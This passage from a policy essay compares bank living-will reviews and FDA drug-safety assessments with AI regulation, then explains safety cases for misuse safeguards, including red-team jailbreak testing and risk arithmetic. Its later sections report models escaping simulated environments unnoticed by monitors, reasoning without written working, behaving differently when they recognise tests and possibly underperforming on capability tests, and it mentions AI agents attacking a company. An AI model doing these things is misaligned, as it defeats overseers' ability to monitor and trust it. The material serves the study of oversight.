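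|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | April 2013 | Significant gaps |
| October 2013 | August 2014 | Shortcomings; 11 plans not credible, according to the FDIC alone |
| July 2015 | April 2016 | Five of eight plans not credible |
| July 2017 | December 2017 | Four of eight needed more work |
| July 2019 | December 2019 | No deficiencies, but shortcomings in six of eight |
| July 2023 | June 2024 | A weakness in four of eight |
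| July 2025 | May 2026 | No shortcomings or deficiencies |

The banks probably got better at planning, since the regulators raised specific problems and later confirmed that the banks had fixed them. For example, the four weaknesses in the 2023 plans all concerned derivatives, and the regulators considered each one resolved by 2026. But the results also depend on how strict the regulators are, and none of these eight banks has failed since the system began, so nobody knows whether a plan that passed would work.

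Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another federal bank regulator, thinks such a failure "will almost certainly not" follow the plan. He also sits on the FDIC's board and abstained from its vote on the 2026 letters. In a statement published by the OCC (2026), he called the process "extralegal" because regulators had used feedback letters to create costly capital and cash requirements without first asking for public comment. The letters had first required plans, then capabilities, and then assurance that the capabilities work.

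Gould's procedural complaint is reasonable, because a demand that applies to every bank is in effect a rule, and the public should be able to comment on it. His prediction about failures is less persuasive as an argument against planning, because a bank that knows which subsidiaries need cash is better prepared even if the crisis takes an unexpected course.

### What the failures of 2023 showed

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed in the spring of 2023. None was among the eight largest banks, but they were the second-, third- and fourth-largest bank failures in American history. The FDIC has a separate planning rule for insured banks of this size, and plans under it focus on how the FDIC would take over and sell the bank.

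In the FDIC's typical timeline, the agency would watch a weakening bank for months and then have up to 90 days for final preparations. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) compares this timeline with three actual failures. The FDIC had one day's notice that Silicon Valley Bank might fail and two days' notice for Signature. It began looking for a buyer for First Republic four days before the bank failed.

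Silicon Valley Bank had been on the FDIC's watch list for 323 days and Signature for 345. But the FDIC planned to start detailed preparations only in a later phase, called heightened monitoring, and both banks collapsed before that phase began. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it waits until a warning becomes serious to prepare. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for only about two and a half days, less time than most of the reporting laws allow for a first report.

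The inspector general also found that the FDIC lacked some of the staff and technology it needed, and hadn't trained key people or rehearsed enough across its divisions. So a regulator can require good plans from companies and still be unready to use them. For Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, the government had to invoke an emergency exception that let the FDIC set aside its duty to choose the cheapest solution.

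The FDIC drew a further lesson in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), a speech to European regulators. Its planning rule had strongly favoured a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC runs until it finds a buyer. In 2023, two such banks steadily lost value as customers kept withdrawing money. The FDIC now prefers to sell a failed bank over a weekend. In April 2025 it stopped requiring banks to plan around a bridge bank or write long analyses of hypothetical failures. It wants them to show that they can quickly assemble the records a buyer would need, an ability officials can test.

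At the same time, the FDIC waived its own rule's credibility standard, calling it "highly subjective". According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), a June 2026 proposal would permanently replace the credibility judgement with a review of whether a bank complied. It would also cut the number of banks covered from 48 to 32. Gould voted for the proposal, calling it "a meaningful step in the right direction", according to the OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement at FDIC Board Meeting* (2026). The Dodd-Frank standard for the largest banks remains in force, though the FDIC expects to discuss changes to that process with the Federal Reserve.

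After more than a decade of experience, the FDIC, one of the two regulators, wants to make fewer adequacy judgements. This may suit the FDIC, because it mainly needs information it can use when it takes over a failed bank. An AI regulator that gave up judging adequacy would have no similar task, since it couldn't deal with a catastrophe afterwards the way the FDIC can take over a failed bank and sell it.

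### How drug makers assess their own safety measures

Since 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for drugs that are useful but too dangerous to allow on the market without special precautions. Pharmaceutical Commerce notes that Congress created this power after an earlier, partly voluntary programme had worked unevenly.

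A strategy starts with goals, such as preventing pregnant women from taking the drug. The mildest measure is a leaflet for patients. The company may also have to send safety information to doctors. For the riskiest drugs, the FDA can require "elements to assure safe use", such as allowing only trained doctors to prescribe the drug or requiring each patient to have a laboratory test before getting it. The strategy for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, uses certified doctors and pharmacies, along with a pregnancy registry.

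The company must then assess whether the measures work. By default, it reports to the FDA by 18 months, three years and seven years after approval of the strategy. For the riskiest drugs, the FDA often wants reports every six or twelve months. It can end the reports after three years if the company has the risk under control. Before the first report, the FDA and the company agree on an assessment plan that lists the data the FDA wants.

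### The inspector general's 2013 study

The Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2013) examines how drug-safety assessments had worked up to the end of 2011. It covers 49 of the 57 strategies for which companies owed at least one assessment by then. The FDA had provided no reviews for the other eight.

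Of the latest 49 assessments, 23 lacked information the FDA had requested, and ten were late, by a median of 17 days. The FDA's reviewers reached the following conclusions about the goals.

| Main measure | Met all goals | Did not | FDA couldn't tell | No conclusion recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements to assure safe use | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Information for doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
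| Leaflet for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

Only one in seven strategies met all its goals. The others may still have protected patients, because the most common failure was that patients or doctors didn't understand a drug's risks well enough, and someone can fail a quiz about a drug and still take it safely. More worryingly, the FDA reached no conclusion on 21 of the 49 strategies, including ten of the 19 for the riskiest drugs.

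In eight of the 17 cases in which reviewers couldn't tell, the reason was missing information. In three others, the assessment came too soon after the strategy began. Reviewers doubted the quality of the surveys in five, often because the samples were too small. If 80% of 50 randomly chosen patients understand a risk, the share among all patients could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. The FDA was partly responsible for the small samples because it hadn't specified a sample size in its assessment plans.

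The FDA also had little power to fix the problem. It could fine a company, or stop it selling the drug, for breaking the strategy itself or missing a legal deadline, but it couldn't enforce the assessment plan. It had never penalised a company over an assessment, even a late one. Reviewers recommended notifying only six of the companies behind the 23 incomplete assessments.

Of the 22 deficiencies FDA reviewers had found in earlier assessments, 19 recurred in the latest ones. Four of the five banks fixed their deficiencies within six months when they faced a deadline and a credible sanction. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a bank controls its own corporate structure, while a drug company has to persuade thousands of doctors and patients to read its warnings. AI developers are more like the banks in this respect, at least for their own filters and monitoring.

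The FDA was also slow, taking more than its target of 60 days for 28 of the 29 reviews to which the target applied, with a median of 69 days. The law required it to evaluate the strictest measures for at least one drug each year, but by the end of 2011 it had done so only for isotretinoin. Officials had no data from before that drug's strategy began, so they struggled to work out what difference it had made.

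### Changes since the study

Since Congress amended the law in July 2012, every assessment has had to address how far the strategy meets each of its goals, or whether the goals or the strategy should change. Previously, this requirement applied only to the strictest measures. The FDA had already begun to drop strategies that consisted only of a leaflet, so that it could concentrate on more dangerous drugs.

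The inspector general made seven recommendations, and the FDA accepted six, including those for clearer assessment plans, better methods than surveys and faster reviews. The seventh was to ask Congress to make assessment plans enforceable. The FDA said only that this should be considered if the chance arose. Even after the accepted changes, researchers later in the decade found no data that could show whether the strictest measures had made drugs safer.

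### What AI regulators could borrow

The most useful practice to borrow from banking is publishing a response to every report. A developer that sends California a quarterly summary may hear nothing back, whereas regulators sent JPMorgan a list of specific faults and the work needed to fix each. The European AI Office could send similar letters about Model Reports and publish them with sensitive details removed. To address Gould's complaint, it should put any demand that applies to all developers into the Code of Practice or formal guidance, after public consultation.

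An AI regulator could also adopt the banking regulators' steps. If a developer tested its biological filters with unusually easy prompts, the regulator could call this a shortcoming and ask for better tests in the next report. If those tests showed that the filters often failed, the regulator could declare a deficiency and give the developer a month to repair them. If the developer missed the deadline, the regulator could let it keep serving existing customers but bar it from giving the model new tools or releasing a more capable one. A very dangerous model would need a faster response. The EU could probably build most of these steps from its existing powers, but California couldn't.

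AI regulators could adopt the FDA's practice of agreeing on goals and data before the measures start. If the goal were "stop at least 99% of hazardous biology requests", with an agreed set of prompts and number of attempts, the regulator and the company would both know in advance what counts as failure. The 2013 study suggests that the regulator must also be able to penalise a company that leaves out the results. The European Model Report already avoids the problem the FDA had with isotretinoin, because it compares each risk with and without the mitigations.

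### Where the comparisons break down

A drug is chemically the same seven years after approval, and a large bank usually changes its structure slowly, but frontier developers replace their best models quickly. On the drug schedule, the first assessment would often arrive about a year after a model was no longer at the frontier. The bank regulators took five to twelve months to respond to the plans in the table above, which would be too slow for most models even if the feedback was excellent. Bank filing schedules would also be too slow for overseeing AI. Banks now file every two or three years, depending on their size, and Gould wants to extend this to five or ten, as Roland (2026) reports in *US regulators should ease banks' 'living will' requirements, OCC's Gould says*.

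Bank and drug regulators also have long records of actual harm. The FDA can count pregnancies among isotretinoin patients, and the FDIC has dealt with failed banks since 1933. An AI regulator has no comparable record of catastrophes, so it has to measure directly whether safeguards work. Long records can still mislead regulators, since the withdrawals at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature were, according to the FDIC, unprecedented in speed and volume.

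The FDA has a further advantage because companies need its approval to sell a drug, and the agency can make the safety strategy a condition of approval. Clinical trials give the agency evidence on benefits and risks before the drug reaches the public. The FRONTIER Act would similarly weigh the benefits of AI models against their risks, but without trials or a general requirement for approval.

Both older systems also need many specialists. The European AI Office, with its 40 safety staff, could hardly assign separate teams to every company and every risk, as the bank regulators do. It could start with the teams that compare companies on a single issue. A few virologists who read the biological sections of every Model Report would soon notice if one developer's test was much easier than the others'.

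## How a regulator could test a claim that safeguards are adequate

In Britain, companies in sectors such as defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe, to get a new system approved, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins explain in *Safety Cases*. An official reviewing a Model Report or a Risk Report has much the same job as someone reviewing a safety case, because test results mean little without an explanation of how they support the conclusion.

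Much of the work on adapting safety cases to AI comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release. AISI has planned a series of safety case sketches for models more advanced than today's, with a focus on loss of control. It wants to publish them where possible so that companies, academics and campaigners can inspect them and argue against them.

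### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "With its filters on, this model does not raise the yearly risk of a biological attack above a stated limit." The evidence might be that testers attacked the filters 300 times and never got through. An argument then connects the evidence to the claim. The 300 failed attacks support the claim only if the testers were at least as skilled as real attackers and customers get the same filters that the testers attacked.

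Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their safety claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise an earlier AI safety case that attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack. A reader of such a case can see what the developer measured but not why the measurement should establish the claim.

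A defeater is an objection that would break the argument if true, for example that the testers wrote only in English. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a worked example. One is that two supposedly separate claims rest on the same kind of test, so a flaw in that test would undermine both. Another is that staff who work with AI agents for a long time may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. This one is marked as open in the table, with a note that more evidence cannot resolve it. An argument can still hold with an open defeater, but a regulator should know about it before deciding.

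The argument a developer needs depends on what its model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates inability cases, in which the developer argues that the model is too weak to cause the harm, from cases that rely on mitigations. If a developer can't rule out that its model would help someone build a biological weapon, it needs the second kind, which is much harder to write.

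### The misuse example, step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a case of this second kind. Three of its six writers were at AISI, and the example follows the institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025). A hypothetical developer has a model that could help people cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths a year.

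The developer first defines a threat model, which narrows a broad danger to one route and one kind of attacker. In the example, the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Someone counts as attempting an attack only if they spend more than two weeks on it. Experts then write a set of requests that such a person would need the model to answer.

This makes the problem measurable, but it leaves out experts and well-funded groups. The developer must therefore also argue that its model adds no significant risk by any other route. The example supports that claim only with experts' assessment of the model's capability tests, so a reviewer should examine the claim closely.

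The developer then pays a red team to get those requests answered. The testers can word a request however they like, start with the easiest ones, and buy known jailbreaks (ways round the safeguards) on the black market. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The results give a curve for each tester, relating hours spent to requests answered.

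In the test that Clymer and colleagues describe, testers earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company, since a shareholder would profit from a release and might not try hard. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

Account bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers receive a notice whenever they would have been banned, and each notice adds a time penalty to their score. The size of the penalty depends on how long a second team takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

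**From effort to risk.** The developer next has to work out whether the effort would deter anyone. Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly risk in three situations: with no model, with an unprotected model and with a safeguarded one. In each situation *s*,

R(s) = a × D × ∫ p_s(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p_s(t) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The model's "uplift" is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model.

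Safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model has a 10% chance of success after 30 days' work, and getting the same answers despite the safeguards takes another 60 days. The novice then needs 90 days to reach 10%, and most novices may give up before then. In symbols, p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success after a given time without and with safeguards, *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number the novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

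AISI's own tests suggest that this standard is hard to meet. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any request, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. That is an improvement, but several hours is a small delay for someone prepared to work for weeks. A developer whose safeguards lasted only that long would have to show that novices are far slower than AISI's testers, or that bans and quick repairs provide the rest of the protection needed.

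**After release.** Safeguards can get weaker once thousands of people start looking for holes in them. The hypothetical developer therefore follows three rules:

1. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. Its red team keeps attacking the model on sale, using any methods that people share online.
3. If the team's results suggest that the risk will cross the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

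AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the second rule as a continuous signal of risk, which a single test before release can't provide.

Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, novices still need a long time to carry out an attack, so the risk takes three months to cross the threshold and a month is fast enough. A month would be far too slow for a cyberattack that takes two days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

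The example also assumes that the safeguards stay switched on, and its main evidence for that is the developer's own commitments. Anthropic's biological filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, so a regulator should also ask for logs showing that the safeguards ran.

### A calculation with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented, and it simplifies the method by assuming that safeguards either hold completely or fail completely.

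Suppose ten novices a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. An unprotected model would raise that chance by two percentage points, to 2.1%. The developer estimates that its safeguards fail in 0.2% of attempts. A successful attack would kill 50,000 people. Before any testing, the regulator set a limit of 50 added deaths a year, on average.

With the safeguards in place, the model adds 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.00004 to the chance that an attempt succeeds. The added risk is therefore

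10 attempts × 0.00004 × 50,000 deaths = 20 expected deaths a year.

An average of 20 deaths a year is below the limit, so the safeguards pass. Without them, the average would be 10,000. In nearly every year the model would cause no deaths, because an average of 20 means one extra attack about every 2,500 years.

The regulator has to set the limit first, because a developer that already knew its result was 60 could find reasons to prefer a limit of 75. (Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer sets its own criteria, and the FRONTIER Act's limit would rise with a model's benefits.)

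British safety law would require more than passing the FRONTIER Act's test. Companies in Britain must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which Feakins and colleagues explain as the point where the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Under that rule, a developer would have to add the cheap extra filter that it could leave out under the FRONTIER Act.

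### What 300 failed attacks prove

The developer's estimate of 0.2% needs evidence. Suppose its red team made 300 attempts and every one failed. If the safeguards' true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300, provided the attempts are independent. For a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So safeguards that fail once in a hundred attempts would still produce a perfect record about one time in twenty, and the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. (A handy approximation for a perfect record is three divided by the number of trials.)

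At a failure rate of 1%, the model in the example would add 100 expected deaths a year, twice the limit, so its safeguards could be inadequate despite the perfect record. The failure rate would have to be below 0.5% for the risk to be within the limit. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600 attempts without a success. Confirming the developer's own figure of 0.2% would take about 1,500.

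Even these numbers are too optimistic, because attacks on an AI model are rarely independent. The 300 attempts might consist of ten methods with 30 small variations on each. If all the variations on a method succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect run only ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

Attackers can also retry and adapt. An attacker who sends 100 prompts, each with a 1% chance of working, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In practice the chance may be higher, since each refusal helps the attacker choose the next prompt. Clymer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring how long a persistent tester takes to succeed, instead of counting how many prompts fail.

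Attackers can share what they learn, too. If someone publishes a jailbreak that always works, the failure rate in the example jumps from 0.2% to nearly 100%, regardless of earlier test results. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, including that attempts are independent. They admit that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. They also warn that if developers overdo this, the tests will raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

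### What a reviewer can do

A reviewer who had the whole safety case, and the power to ask for more, could check it in several ways.

- **Rerun the tests** with different people and new requests. The developer may have adjusted its filters to stop the methods its own red team used, so a fresh team could get through much faster. The European AI Office already has the power to do this for models on the market.
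- **Inspect random samples** of the red team's conversations, chosen by the reviewer, to check that all 300 failures really were failures.
- **Vary the assumptions** to find out which ones decide the result.
- **Compare past forecasts with outcomes.** If a developer predicted that outsiders would need 200 hours to break its last filter and they needed 20, its next prediction deserves less trust.
- **Interview staff** without their managers. Testers know whether they had enough time, and engineers know which traffic the filters don't cover.

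Comparing experts' forecasts with outcomes is especially useful because misuse cases depend so heavily on expert judgement. In the 2025 example, the only evidence listed for the uplift model's inputs is "expert assessment". Nobody can check directly whether ten novices a year attempt an attack, but the same experts' record on other predictions would at least show whether they tend to be too optimistic.

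The table varies the assumptions in the invented example.

| Assumption | Expected deaths a year | Within the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own figures | 20 | Yes |
| 20 attempts a year instead of 10 | 40 | Yes |
| The unprotected model adds five percentage points instead of two | 50 | Only just |
| The safeguards fail in 1% of attempts instead of 0.2% | 100 | No |
| 20 attempts a year and a 1% failure rate | 200 | No |

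The filters' failure rate matters most here, and it is also the number a regulator can best check. A regulator with a small staff should therefore try to get past the filters before debating the number of terrorists.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with customers. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons to accept this assumption when assessing misuse risks. Models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and a model with bad aims of its own would be unlikely to want to help novices build weapons. The second reason still seems sound, but findings from 2026 have weakened the first.

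In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might get worse. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

According to the Chinese news site ifeng (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could solve only six-minute problems this way. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't catch a plan that the model never writes down.

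AISI also told models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

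In 96% of runs in another AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. But a test isn't worthless just because a model recognizes it, and researchers disagree about how much recognition changes a model's behavior.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six made the safe choice less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test.

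In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reports that the rate of cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one task fell from 34% to 7% when the model was given an extra line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only that task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If the result holds, a regulator who saw only the 7% figure would badly underestimate how often the model cheats when it isn't told that its behaviour is being measured.

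A developer should measure how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its test results, and in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 reports strong signs of test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts but gives little idea of how the model would have behaved without it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

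A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some safety cases more than others. The misuse case is fairly robust because filters that run separately from the model work the same way whether or not the model recognises a test. Its weak point is the estimate of what the unprotected model can do. If the model deliberately did badly on a biology test, the example's figure of two percentage points would be too low. A case that a model has no harmful aims of its own is weakened more, because it depends almost entirely on how the model behaves when people are watching.

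*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that developers narrow their claims once they know that a model behaves differently under test. A developer could then claim that its model refused 99% of hazardous requests in tests the model appeared to recognise, but it would need further evidence, most obviously from real conversations, to claim the same rate for customers' requests. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and actual use, and a regulator could ask every developer for the same comparison.

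Regulators could also ask for regular figures on whether a model's written reasoning is still good evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions and suggests an indicator for each. If several indicators worsen at once, the one earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

### The Nimrod review and confirmation bias

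Some safety experts object to the use of safety cases because a company that sets out to argue that its product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The standard example involves an aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The plane's safety case, finished the year before, had not identified the danger. It took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official review's description of it as "riddled with errors". Those involved widely assumed that the plane was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown for 30 years.

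In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review, recalls that the air force left the safety case to the manufacturers, and that none of the people who flew or serviced the planes took part. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks in it were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that proved fatal. He calls such cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" and says auditors tended to check the process a company used to write its case instead of the substance. The Illinois auditors could easily make the same mistake.

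MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the broader danger as a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but spend little time making anything safer. AI developers have reason to worry about this too. Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to be badly misaligned draws partly on experience with earlier models. That experience is relevant evidence, but it can mislead, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying did.

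Haddon-Cave nevertheless defended safety cases as "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would start from what could go wrong. He also wanted them short enough for people to read and use, with equipment operators helping to write them. He thought writers should argue that the risks are under control, since no system is absolutely safe.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, reply that a proper safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. They compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development. Tests before release are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe. AI safety cases have mostly tried to show, just before release, that nobody has found a serious problem. On this view,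 the misuse example should also explain what the developer did about dangerous biology in the training data, years before a red team tested the model.

This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the bias, because a company can be too optimistic at every stage. Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection, which carries some weight because Habli also helped write the defence by Feakins and colleagues. A regulator could counter the bias by paying a separate team to write the best case that the safeguards are *inadequate*, and by requiring the developer to list every defeater it has not answered.

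Habli and colleagues also find very little evidence on whether safety cases make anything safer. Most of it is interviews with practitioners and accounts of successful projects, and it is hard to run the same engineering project both with and without a safety case. The alternative is usually a detailed technical standard that every company must follow. For frontier AI, such a standard would have to specify which filters are good enough against attackers who keep changing their methods, so regulators may have to use safety cases before anyone knows how well they work.
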